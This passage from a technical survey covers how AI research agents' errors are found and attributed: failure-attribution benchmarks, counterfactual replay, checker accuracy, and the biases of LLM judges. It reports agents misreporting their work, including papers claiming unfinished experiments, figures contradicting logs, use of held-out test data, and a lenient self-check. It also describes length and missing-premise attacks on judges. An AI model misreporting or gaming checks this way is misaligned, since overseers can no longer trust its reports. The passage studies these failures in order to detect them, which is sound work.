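A label on a finished report can't show where the fault began. From the report alone, AI-Q's false claim about the Space Force would look like a generation failure, although it came from the search tool. The DEFT team told its models to identify kinds of failure, not to analyse causes in depth. DEFT can help a developer choose which problems to investigate, but the developer needs the trace to investigate them.

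Yu and colleagues assign their labels from traces, which lets them see what the agent had retrieved before it went wrong. Their categories for deep research each combine a symptom with some indication of its cause:

- Contradiction neglect and sourcing bias means that the agent fails to reconcile conflicting sources and relies on those it met early or saw most prominently. It produces hidden disagreement.
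- Synthesis hallucination means that the agent lacks evidence for something the report has to contain and fills the gap with what the model remembers. A request for a table with a figure in every cell could easily cause this.
- Goal drifting means that accumulated material distracts the agent from the user's question or formatting requirements. The resulting report may represent its sources perfectly well.

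Yu and colleagues hold that a good report must be grounded in the retrieved evidence, consistent across sources, and complete with respect to the question. The road-deaths report answers the question completely and draws each count from a source, but it combines the sources incorrectly. Yu and colleagues' category of contradiction neglect doesn't quite fit this fault, since the pages never contradict each other.

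### Copied sources and unlike figures

Detectors for some of the eight distortions have at least been compared with human judgement. SmoothScore covers lost qualifications, raised certainty, overgeneralisation and disagreement among cited documents. Support checks partly cover gaps filled from memory, although a claim without a source may still be true. But neither SmoothScore's tests nor DeepTRACE's show how often these methods would catch copied sources or unlike figures.

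Counting copies as independent sources can make weak evidence look very strong. If three pages each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if two of them copied the third. Merging pages with the same address, as Argus does, doesn't help when the copies are on different sites. An agent that cited KPMG's report and three of the publications that repeated it would give four addresses for a claim with one origin. An auditor can look for shared wording, the same oddly precise number or a link back to the original, and can treat the earliest page as the source unless there is evidence otherwise. Shared wording doesn't prove that one page copied another, since two reporters may independently quote the same statistic from the same official table. The table is then the single source, even if both reporters checked it carefully.

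Recalculating figures that use different definitions is easy to automate, but finding the definitions isn't. They may be in a footnote, on a separate methods page or in an earlier edition of the same statistics. An auditor can have a model extract the unit, period, population and counting rule for every number in a comparison, and require it to write "not stated" when it can't find one. The output then shows a mismatch if the model finds the 24-hour rule, or a missing definition if it doesn't. Either one shows that the comparison needs checking, but the problem can go unnoticed if the model instead fills in "30 days" from memory.

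## Finding the step where an error began

Once an auditor knows that a conclusion is false, they have to find the step that made it false, a task called failure attribution. Researchers define the step at fault in at least three ways, and these definitions can identify different steps in the same run.

### Three meanings of "the step at fault"

- The earliest error is the first step that gets something wrong.
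- The decisive error is the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run.
- The last failed hand-off is the latest point at which an agent's output departed from its input. Hirsch and colleagues' backward tracing stops there.

In this variant of the road-deaths run, the agents make several mistakes:

| Step | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The searcher misreads A's 2015 count as 2,100 instead of 2,000 | Earliest error |
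| 2 | The searcher copies B's 2024 count correctly, with the 24-hour footnote | No error |
| 3 | The researcher notes "700 deaths" for B and drops the 24-hour limit | Decisive error |
| 4 | The orchestrator calculates falls of 29% for A and 30% for B, and concludes that B did better | Follows from the notes |
| 5 | The orchestrator puts the conclusion in the report without a citation | Last failed hand-off |

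Correcting step 1 reduces A's fall to 25%, so the report still names B. If the researcher keeps the 24-hour limit at step 3, the orchestrator can convert 700 deaths to 910 and name A, even if the misreading at step 1 remains. Adding the citation at step 5 makes the false conclusion easier to check but doesn't correct it.

*RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a step as decisive when the run would succeed if everything before that step stayed the same, a feasible correct action replaced the original one, and the system continued from there. The step at fault is the earliest decisive step.

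Which error counts as decisive depends on what happens after the correction. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead allows the rest of the run "to unfold correctly". Taken literally, this would make step 1 decisive, because an agent that made no further mistakes would also keep the 24-hour limit. The decisive error can differ from the earliest error only if the agent is free to repeat its later mistakes.

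Where an error began also depends on what counts as an error. The plan for this run, made before step 1, didn't include checking how each country counts road deaths. Including that check might have prevented the problem, but careful auditors could disagree about whether leaving it out was a mistake.

The earliest error is often harmless. Qi and colleagues had three people mark every local error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, about 7.6 per run, but only one in each run was decisive. Of the others, the agents later repaired 62%, 31% persisted to the end, and 7% were never repaired but had no effect.

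### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the benchmark Who&When, with 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked one responsible agent and one decisive step in each run. Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of asking a language model for the same information:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and step.
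- Step by step: the model reads the log in order and decides after each step whether the decisive error has just occurred.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

In these tests, accuracy reached 53.5% for the agent but only 14.2% for the step. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, repeated the comparison with a newer model, GLM-5.2:

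| Strategy | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |

Reading everything at once gets within three steps of the error's origin more often than any other method, though it finds the exact step least often. Its score more than doubles when answers that are one step off count as correct, so the model may often pick a neighbouring step or miscount. Such a mistake would matter little to an auditor who reads the surrounding steps anyway.

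Two recent models found the decisive step less often in long runs than in short ones. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, report that 126 of the 184 runs have at most ten steps, while the other 58 average 52. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted the models directly. Claude Opus 5 found the decisive step in 50.8% of the short runs and 35.7% of the long ones, and GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 52.4% and 35.7%. The scores on long runs are consistent with a test set of only 28 such runs, in which case a single run would change a score by almost four percentage points.

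People also find it hard to agree on the decisive step. For a separate benchmark, Qi and colleagues had three people label each of 486 failed runs. They measured agreement with a version of kappa for more than two labellers. It was 0.91 for tool-use runs averaging 29 steps but only 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120 steps.

### TELBench: errors in research runs

TELBench, released in June 2026, covers only research agents, whereas Who&When covers agents for many kinds of task. Wang and colleagues ran three models in two agent frameworks on 465 tasks, which produced the 2,790 runs described earlier. At least one harmful error occurred in 67.7% of all runs, 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful runs. The error rate per span was far higher when agents made decisions or wrote the final answer than when they retrieved information.

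Gaps in evidence were the most common error, but runs with them failed less often than runs with some rarer errors, such as skipped checks or fixation on one candidate answer.

Two language models first flagged possible errors in each run, and two experts then checked these and added any they thought were missing. Experts who start from a model's suggestions may overlook errors that neither model flagged. If so, the benchmark overstates how well models find errors.

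### How DRIFT audits claims

DRIFT, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, looks for claims that the agent came to rely on without enough evidence. It has three main stages:

1. A model reads the whole run and builds a ledger of claims. For each claim, it records the span that introduced it, the span where it first mattered, the later spans that used it, and whether the agent treated it as tentative or settled.
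2. A model searches the trace for evidence and rates the support for each important claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting.
3. A model follows the badly supported claims through the run. It marks a span as an error only if the agent commits to such a claim there, or reuses, amplifies or finalises it.

In the snooker example from the paper, an agent had to identify a match from clues about both players and add up their points. In the first span, it chose the 2021 UK Championship final before checking the clues. In the seventh, it used the year Zhao Xintong turned professional to satisfy a clue about the loser, although Zhao had won. Wang and colleagues note that simpler checkers often catch this contradiction but miss the earlier mistake that led to it. A ledger links the two spans through the claim that this final was the right match.

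For the road-deaths run, the ledger would contain the claim that B made faster progress. The second stage could rate the support for this claim as direct, because the trace contains all four counts, or as conflicting, if the model detects that the footnote undermines the comparison. Like a provenance graph, the ledger could omit the unstated assumption that all the counts use the same definition.

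### DRIFT's results

The table compares DRIFT with a plain prompt that gives the same model the whole run. A checker finds the first error if the earliest span it flags is also the earliest span the experts marked.

| Model | F1, plain prompt | F1, DRIFT | First error found, plain prompt | First error found, DRIFT | First error found in hard cases, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 54.9% | 11.3% | 24.1% | 12.0% |
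| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 52.5% | 14.9% | 20.8% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 50.5% | 10.3% | 23.7% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 48.4% | 15.7% | 19.9% | 9.0% |

In the failed runs of the full collection, 17.4% of spans are errors. If the share in the test is similar, a checker that flagged every span would have an F1 of roughly 30%. With a plain prompt, two of the four models scored below even this very low baseline. DRIFT clearly scored above it.

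Its gains in finding the first error are much smaller, at most 13.4 percentage points. A test run has 12 spans on average, so a random guess would be right about 8% of the time, and DRIFT does little or no better than that in the hard cases. The labels may be part of the difficulty. The labelling rules don't count tentative hypotheses as errors, so a careful reader might put the first snooker error in the third span, where the agent called the match a strong candidate, instead of in the first.

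The selection of test cases also affects the scores. Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 of the 1,890 runs that contained errors, choosing those with clear boundaries between spans, errors that could be proven from the trace alone, and enough harmless spans to act as distractors. Ordinary runs will often be messier. Because every test run contains an error, the scores don't show how often DRIFT would raise a false alarm on a clean run.

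### Following the dependencies between steps

Other methods examine more closely how one step uses another. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has a model describe how the task should be solved. The model receives the question, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer, but not the intermediate steps, so the agent's reasoning can't mislead it. The method then summarises the run at several levels of detail and picks out suspicious steps.

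Next, the model labels the links between these steps. A later step may build on an earlier error, correct it, introduce a new one, or make no use of it. An error is no longer a candidate if a later step corrects it or no later step uses it. For up to three remaining candidates, the model judges whether correcting the error would have made the run succeed. It then compares the best candidate with the steps around it.

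FALAT found the exact step in 46.0% of the short Who&When runs with the model MiniMax 2.5. Its best result on the long runs was 29.1%, with DeepSeek V3.2. That figure rose to only 49.1% when Rafi and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the correct one, so many of the misses were off by more than five steps.

Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, draws a graph of which steps use information from which earlier steps. It then draws a second graph of how suspected errors spread, and a model uses both to choose the decisive step. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the decisive step in 52.7% of all the Who&When runs, compared with 31.5% for the best of the three simple strategies. When the final model received the same candidate steps without the links showing how errors spread, accuracy fell to 40.2%, which is good evidence that the links help. But in runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the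 decisive step only 17.2% of the time.

DeFA's list of candidates included the marked step in 83.2% of the runs, but its final choice was often a different step. An auditor might therefore learn more from reading the whole list than from relying on the final choice.

DeFA reached 80.3% on text runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but reading the whole run at once still scored 69.7%. Each run in the benchmark has one error inserted on purpose, after which the agent continues, so the step where the failure began is known exactly. A single planted error is probably easier to find than a real one surrounded by several others.

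Qi and colleagues' method, TRAJDEBUG, tracks whether the agent later repaired each error and whether the error had a lasting effect. For example, a repaired mistake can still matter if the repair took up more than half of the run. Across seven sets of runs, TRAJDEBUG scored 34.1% on average, compared with 31.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a direct prompt. On the long Who&When runs, however, TRAJDEBUG scored 22.4%, compared with 27.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 with a direct prompt.

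A newer model can raise scores more than a more elaborate method does. GPT-5.6 Terra with a plain prompt scored higher than FALAT did with older models, though on a smaller set of runs. Deng and colleagues used the same model for every method they compared, and DeFA still scored well above the others, so its structure has some value apart from the choice of model.

### Signals inside a language model

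Several methods published in October 2026 use a model's internal activations instead of its written verdict. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use activations to address what they call downstream contamination, in which later steps look worse than the mistake that caused them. For instance, a wrong click may look normal, while the failed attempts to recover from it look obviously wrong.

Their method, SOAP, passes the log through an open model, which need not be the one that ran the agent. It scores each step by how far the model's activations differ from the usual pattern, then passes some of the later steps' scores back to the steps they drew on:

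new score of a step = its own score + γ × the average score of later steps, weighted by their dependence on it

The method estimates dependence from the model's attention, which indicates how strongly the model draws on one part of the text when processing another. Suppose the researcher's note scores 3, the final report scores 4, and only the report draws on the note. With γ = 0.6, the note's new score is 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.4. The report stays at 4 because nothing follows it, so the method ranks the note as the most likely source of the error.

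With a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the decisive step in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs and 34.5% of the long ones. When it didn't pass scores back, it found the step in 39.2% and 33.3%, so this stage helped mainly with short runs. SOAP learns its usual pattern from failed runs without step labels, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels from a fifth of the runs to choose its settings.

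Zheng and colleagues tested whether small models encode information about the faulty step that doesn't appear in their answers. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to recognise steps that people had marked as decisive. On the short runs with Qwen 7B, the probe identified the step 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model encodes more information about the failure than its answers contain.

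That conclusion may be too strong, because the probe learned from labelled examples, whereas the prompted model had no such training. A probe might pick up regularities in the labels, such as which agents people tend to blame, without representing what caused the failure. Jin and colleagues also found that decisive steps don't stand out clearly in a model's last-layer activations. They trained another model on labelled runs to separate those steps from the others, and it beat the strongest earlier method by 5.7 percentage points on the short runs and 9.2 on the long ones.

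An auditor can use these methods to decide which steps to read first. A high score marks a step as suspect but doesn't show why, so someone still has to work out what went wrong there.

### Correcting a step and rerunning the agent

All the methods so far infer the cause from a finished log. FALAT and DeFA ask a model to imagine the effect of a correction, and the people who labelled Who&When also worked from logs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a log can't separate the cause of a failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They want researchers to support such explanations by changing the suspected cause and running the agent again, which is called counterfactual replay:

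1. Restore the run to the suspect step.
2. Make two versions, one with the original step and one with the correction, and keep everything before that step the same.
3. Let the agent continue from each version several times.
4. Compare the two success rates.

Reruns with the original step are necessary because agents behave differently from run to run. Suppose the agent would succeed in 20% of reruns without any correction. If an auditor corrects ten harmless steps, one at a time, and reruns the agent once after each, the chance of at least one success is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An auditor who blames the earliest step whose correction was followed by success would then usually blame a harmless step.

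More reruns reduce this risk. The figures below are invented. The last column gives the probability of seeing a gap at least this large, in the same direction, if the correction made no difference.

| Reruns of each version | Successes with the original step | Successes with the correction | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 10% |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 3% |
| 20 | 4 | 14 | Under 1% |

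An auditor who tests many steps needs stronger evidence for each, because one of them may show a large gap in success rates by luck. Reruns also make the definition of a decisive error less clear. A correction that raises the success rate from 20% to 70% matters a great deal, but the run still fails 30% of the time. The auditor should report both rates instead of labeling the step decisive or not.

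The correction must also change only what the auditor wants to test. Adding "within 24 hours" to the researcher's note tests the effect of the missing definition. Adding "so this figure can't be compared with the others" also gives the orchestrator the conclusion. Any new text might prompt the agent to think again, so a useful control is to add irrelevant text of about the same length.

Restoring the earlier state is hard because a saved copy can leave out something that affects later steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated task at 24 points and continued from each copy with a fixed program instead of a language model. The copies looked identical and matched each other every time. But they departed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed randomly 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position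 in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final grade was the same in every case, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem.

For a research agent, the web is a bigger source of differences between runs. An auditor can supply the saved pages again, but a corrected agent may run a search that the original never made. That search has to use the live web, where results may have changed since the first run. Running both versions over the same period makes the comparison fairer, although neither then reproduces the original conditions exactly.

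Several methods already rerun agents. DoVer edits a plan or message at a saved point and resumes the run. REFLECT inserts a repair message and, as controls, inserts an irrelevant message or puts the repair at the wrong step. Causal Agent Replay comes closest to the procedure above because it estimates a range of outcomes after each change, but its paper validates it only on two artificial models of cause and effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of the papers on these methods reports how closely the restored runs match the originals. Their own experiments tested restoring saved states but did not trace any agent's failure to a cause.

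### Errors that arise only from combining correct steps

Some merging errors occur in a single step, and existing methods can find them. In one Who&When run, an agent retrieved a table of the highest-grossing films, and a second agent compared it with another ranking to count the films in both. The second agent had all the information it needed, including a table that correctly placed *Demon Slayer* tenth, but it left the film out and counted five shared films instead of six. DeFA traced the failure to the comparison, the same step that human annotators had labeled.

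The road-deaths run is harder to label when each agent's output is consistent with its input. Who&When requires one decisive error, and TELBench marks spans as errors, so a labeller has to mark either the note as incomplete or the comparison as relying on an unstated assumption. Both choices are defensible, and a method could score badly just because its choice differs from the labeller's.

Rafi and colleagues come closer to covering this case by formally defining the fault as the smallest set of steps that, if all corrected, would lead to the right answer. But in their experiments they look for one step per run, and they acknowledge that the method may be less precise when failures come from interacting errors. Deng and colleagues mention EDGE, which looks for several errors in the same run, but this is different from finding a harmful combination of steps that are each correct. None of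 these studies measures how often a method finds such a combination.

Counterfactual replay can test for one if the auditor changes two things separately and then together. In this invented example, the auditor reruns the orchestrator 20 times under each condition and counts the correct answers:

| | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to compare definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Note says "700 deaths" | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
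| Note says "700 deaths within 24 hours" | 3 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Either change alone has almost no effect, but making both nearly always produces the right answer. The failure came from both an incomplete note and an orchestrator that didn't check definitions. An auditor who tested one step at a time would probably conclude that neither was at fault.

A run of 12 spans has 66 pairs, so testing every pair with 20 reruns would take 1,320 reruns before any controls. The auditor therefore needs a reason to suspect a particular pair, such as a comparison and the notes that supplied its figures, before testing it.

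## Measuring how far the checkers can be trusted

Most of these checks rely on an LLM judge at some point, and judges make mistakes. An auditor needs to know any checker's recall (the share of wrong claims it catches) and its false-alarm rate (the share of sound claims it wrongly flags). A single accuracy figure combines the two, as with the 76% match with human labels for Hirsch and colleagues' method and the 5% and 13% error rates of DeepHalluBench's claim checker.

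### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an agent's reports contain 1,000 claims, of which 5% are wrong. A checker catches 80% of the wrong claims and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Wrong claims | Sound claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are correct, or 30%. Sound claims outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more flags than the real errors do. An auditor who treated every flag as an error would report an error rate of 13.5%, nearly three times the true rate. Accuracy is also a poor measure of the checker, which judges 89.5% of the claims correctly, because a checker that never flagged anything would score 95%.

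The auditor doesn't have this table at the start, but can estimate it from a hand-checked sample. People check all 135 flags and find that 40 of them mark real errors. They also check a random fifth of the unflagged claims, because the flags alone can't reveal the errors the checker missed. Of these 173 claims, 2 are wrong, so the auditor multiplies by five and estimates that the checker missed 10 errors. This puts its recall at 40 out of 50 errors, or 80%, and its false-alarm rate at 95 out of 950 correct claims, or 10%.

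With these two rates, the auditor can correct the apparent error rate of later reports without checking every flag:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, the true 5%.

The corrected error rate is only as accurate as the estimates of the false-alarm rate and recall. If the false-alarm rate is 8%, flagging 13.5% of claims implies a true error rate of 7.6%, and if it is 12%, the true rate is 2.2%. Recall is also uncertain, because finding 2 errors in a random sample of 173 of the 865 unflagged claims is compatible with 2 to about 33 missed errors in total, which puts recall between 55% and 95%. Both rates may also change when the agent writes about a new subject or runs on a new model.

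A checker with high overall recall can also miss most errors of one type. Suppose 40 of the 50 errors are misread figures and 10 are false comparisons. A checker that catches 39 of the misread figures and one of the false comparisons has a recall of 80%, but it is nearly useless against errors made in merging. The auditor should therefore calculate recall separately for each type of error.

### Sampling for rare but serious errors

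If 5 of the 1,000 claims contain errors that would reverse a report's conclusion, a random sample of 100 claims will miss all 5 about 59% of the time. It is better to sort the claims by how much depends on them, check all the important ones, and sample the rest.

Suppose the 1,000 claims include 50 headline conclusions and comparisons. People check all 50, plus a random 95 of the other 950, and find 6 wrong conclusions and 4 wrong ordinary claims. Each ordinary claim in the sample stands for ten, so the estimate is 6 + 40 = 46 errors, or 4.6%. Dividing the 10 errors found by the 145 claims checked would give 6.9%, which is too high because conclusions are overrepresented in the sample and are wrong more often.

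Sorting claims by the checker's confidence would be a poor substitute, because the claims it passes with high confidence include the errors it can't detect. The false comparison in the road-deaths report can pass a citation check, so it might be sampled only because it is the report's conclusion.

If serious errors are still too rare to estimate recall reliably, the auditor can plant some, for example by deleting "within 24 hours" from several notes, and count how many of the resulting false comparisons the checker flags. Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, as they were for DEER's verifier.

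### When the experts are wrong

All these calculations assume that the people doing the hand checks are right. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *DeepFact* with PhD-level specialists who had each published peer-reviewed work in their field as first author. Each specialist proposed six research questions. From the six AI-written reports that answered them, they picked the three they felt most confident checking.

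A quarter of the claims the specialists checked were hidden tests with known answers. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing these tests, but not which claims were tests. Some tests were narrow claims that the cited source supported. Most were genuine sentences that the researchers had altered, for instance by citing the wrong source, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a qualification.

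The specialists correctly judged 87 of the 143 known-answer claims in the test set, or 60.8%. Since 120 of the claims contained planted errors, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. Only 23 claims were sound, so at least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes were planted errors that they accepted. The result is therefore mainly evidence that experts miss plausible falsehoods. Their accuracy could be quite different on an ordinary report with fewer errors. The test set has 15 reports, three per specialist, so it probably reflects the work of about five people.

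Huang and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of expert labels is a poor answer key, and propose a procedure called Audit-then-Score:

1. Experts label the claims, which gives a first answer key.
2. An AI agent, the challenger, checks the same claims.
3. Where it disagrees with the key, it submits a verdict with evidence.
4. An auditor compares that evidence with the reasoning behind the existing label, and changes the label only if the challenger's case is stronger.
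5. The challenger then receives a score against the revised key.

With experts as auditors and a stronger challenger in each round, accuracy on the known-answer claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The later rounds also took less expert time. The first labelling took about two-thirds of the experts' time, and the number of claims that needed their attention fell from 621 to 182.

The study also tracks how experts responded to a challenger. These shares match the first audit round:

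| Expert at first | Challenger | Expert after the audit | Share of known-answer claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

The challenger alone was right about 73% of the time, so the audited labels were more accurate than either the experts' or the challenger's. Experts accepted most of the good challenges and rejected most of the bad ones.

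The last row shows the procedure's weakness. When the expert and the challenger make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so nobody looks at the claim again. These errors could be detected only because the correct answers were already known.

Over time, a judge and its answer key can come to share such errors. DeepFact-Eval, the team's own fact-checking agent, scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark, 14.3 points above the best earlier system. Part of that lead may come from its role as a challenger, in which it helped write the key. On SciFact, an older benchmark, its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% after a review of the cases where it disagreed with the key. Such a review can only raise the score, because it skips every claim that the agent and the key both get wrong.

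Huang and colleagues note that repeated updates could fit the benchmark to the tendencies of the agents involved. They plan to use mostly AI auditors for future updates, and to have experts re-audit the benchmark once more than 5% of the labels have changed. An auditor who adopts the procedure should also recheck a random sample of the agreements, and keep some claims with known answers that no challenger can influence.

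### Judges that reward length and fill in gaps

LLM judges also respond to features unrelated to whether a claim is true. Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*, had judges choose the more logical of two reports, then altered reports in 300 sampled cases. Some alterations added a logical defect, such as removing the link between the evidence and a conclusion. Others kept the logic and changed only surface features. An alteration counted as a successful attack if the judge preferred the altered report.

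Of the surface changes, extra length misled judges most consistently. More elaborate structure and the mere appearance of evidence also misled some judges, while rewording qualifications had little effect.

OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, was unusually likely to prefer reports with missing steps in the argument. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such judges work out the missing step themselves and so don't notice that it is missing. In the road-deaths report, the missing step is "All four counts use the same definition", which a judge could easily fill in without checking. The explanation is plausible, but the results don't establish that reasoning is the cause, and GPT-5 resisted these attacks much better.

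In the main test, a judge had to pick the same winner as the human experts whichever report came first. On questions from deep research benchmarks, GPT-5 did so for 63% of the pairs and the best general-purpose model, Qwen3-Max, for 74%. The experts also disagreed with each other. Their kappa was 0.37 without a rubric and 0.71 with one written for the particular pair of reports. With that rubric, they agreed least on internal consistency, where kappa was only 0.42. This criterion covers whether a report's definitions and quantities are compatible, which is the judgement the road-deaths comparison requires.

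An auditor can repeat these attacks on any judge by padding a report the judge has passed, or deleting a necessary premise, and checking whether the verdict changes. Recording the judge's objections separately from its score also helps. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) describes an experiment called BadScientist, in which LLM reviewers sometimes flagged integrity problems in unsound papers and still rated them favourably.

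### Reviewers who share the writer's evidence

Many research agents have a second agent review the draft. Rasheed and colleagues argue that this reviewer often works from the same evidence trace as the writer, so it confirms that the draft matches the trace but misses errors made in earlier steps. For example, if the researcher's note misreports a figure, a reviewer that sees only the note will approve the figure.

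A reviewer can also end up using the writer's checklist. In *Grading the Graders* (2026), a judge verified a condition written by the model under test, and it could do so accurately even when the condition itself was wrong. In the road-deaths run, the orchestrator might ask its reviewer to confirm that each count matches its page, and the reviewer would correctly confirm all four.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested two other kinds of independence, using 30 AI-written pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. The model that wrote them reviewed them either in the original conversation or in a fresh session, and models from other companies reviewed them separately.

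- Starting a fresh session made little difference. F1 was 28.6%, against 27.1% in the original conversation, and the gap was not statistically significant.
- Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the planted errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%, a significant improvement.
- That pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from a stronger reviewer and not from having two different ones.
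- A small model from another company did no better than the original model.

Every reviewer in Song's experiment read the same finished piece, so the results don't show what a reviewer gains from seeing the original sources. A direct test would give one judge the same reports with the writer's notes, with the original pages, or with both, and count the planted upstream errors it found in each condition. Neither Song nor Rasheed and colleagues ran such a test. The case for giving reviewers independent evidence therefore rests mostly on logic. That logic is strong for a misread number, because a reviewer who sees only the notes can't detect the mistake.

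A different model isn't a fully independent checker either. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among three leading judges was about as accurate as the best of the three.

Some systems try to separate the reviewer from the writer more thoroughly. In the theoretical physics system described in *Solver Agent* (2026), reviewers can recalculate a result with their own tools, though the paper acknowledges that they can still miss a defect. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the component that sets the final requirements never sees the candidate's account of its work. A research agent could similarly have a judge read only the question and list what a sound answer needs. For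 a comparison of two countries, the list might well include a common definition, which a judge that starts from the finished report may never ask for.

### Defects in 114 of 135 AI-written papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, examined what happens when agents carry out research and check it themselves. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to existing papers and set conditions each follow-up had to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15, with no time limit and up to five further rounds to improve their work. GPT-6 Astra then judged each resulting paper together with its code and logs.

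None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. A paper could have several defects:

| Defect | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparison or conclusion | 21 |
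| Misreported results for the method used as a baseline | 15 |
| Fixed values presented as computed results | 2 |

A paper failed if it failed even one item. If the pass mark had been 90% of the items, 31 papers would have passed instead of 21, so the strict rule explains only a small part of the result.

EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) presents the study by Lee and colleagues as evidence of the limits of checking only the final manuscript. The study didn't have anyone review the manuscripts alone, so it can't show how many defects such a review would miss. But the three most common defects are differences between a paper and its code or records. For example, one paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and someone reading only the paper would have no reason to doubt the figure.

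Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that the agents' own checks were too lenient in 58 of them. Claude Fable 5, for example, wrote a program to confirm that it had finished its experiments, but took the list of experiments from the program that launched them. The check reported 41 of 41 complete, although four planned experiments were missing from that list. A reviewer who relies on the writer's notes can miss omissions in the same way.

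The figure of 114 depends on the judge. Lee and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with criticisms from the scientists, and it agreed with all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. But a comparison that starts from the scientists' criticisms can't reveal false alarms, and the questions put to the scientists didn't cover integrity. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Each judge was highly consistent when it repeated its own work, yet the two disagreed, so consistency doesn't prove that a judge is right. Most of the 30 papers failed under both judges.

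### Real numbers with the wrong meaning

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked individual numbers by hand. Of 211 reported results, 53 lacked proper support, but 47 of those 53 appeared in the agent's files, attached to a different experiment, run or statistic. For example, one paper reported a standard deviation as if it were an average error. When the results are weighted to represent all the numbers in the sampled papers, about four in five unsupported numbers appeared in the files but were misattributed. Such numbers resemble the 700 deaths in the road-deaths report.

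A program that only looks for the number somewhere in the files is almost useless against such errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter rule-based checker, which compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to it in the files. To guard against coincidence, the match also has to be better than those for ten slightly different numbers. They compared it with an LLM verifier, Claude Opus 5.5:

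| Method | Properly supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 100% | 94% |
| Rule-based checker | 49% | 13% |
| LLM verifier | 95% | 36% |

The rule-based checker accepts far fewer unsupported numbers, but it also rejects half of the supported ones, so most of the numbers it rejects are supported. On claims the researchers hadn't used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were supported. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest accepting the numbers that pass the rules, having an LLM sort the rest, and having people make the final decisions on those.

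### Dividing the work among rules, judges and people

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends fixed rules wherever they can do the job, with LLM judges for the rest and regular comparison with human judgement. For a research report, an auditor could divide the work like this:

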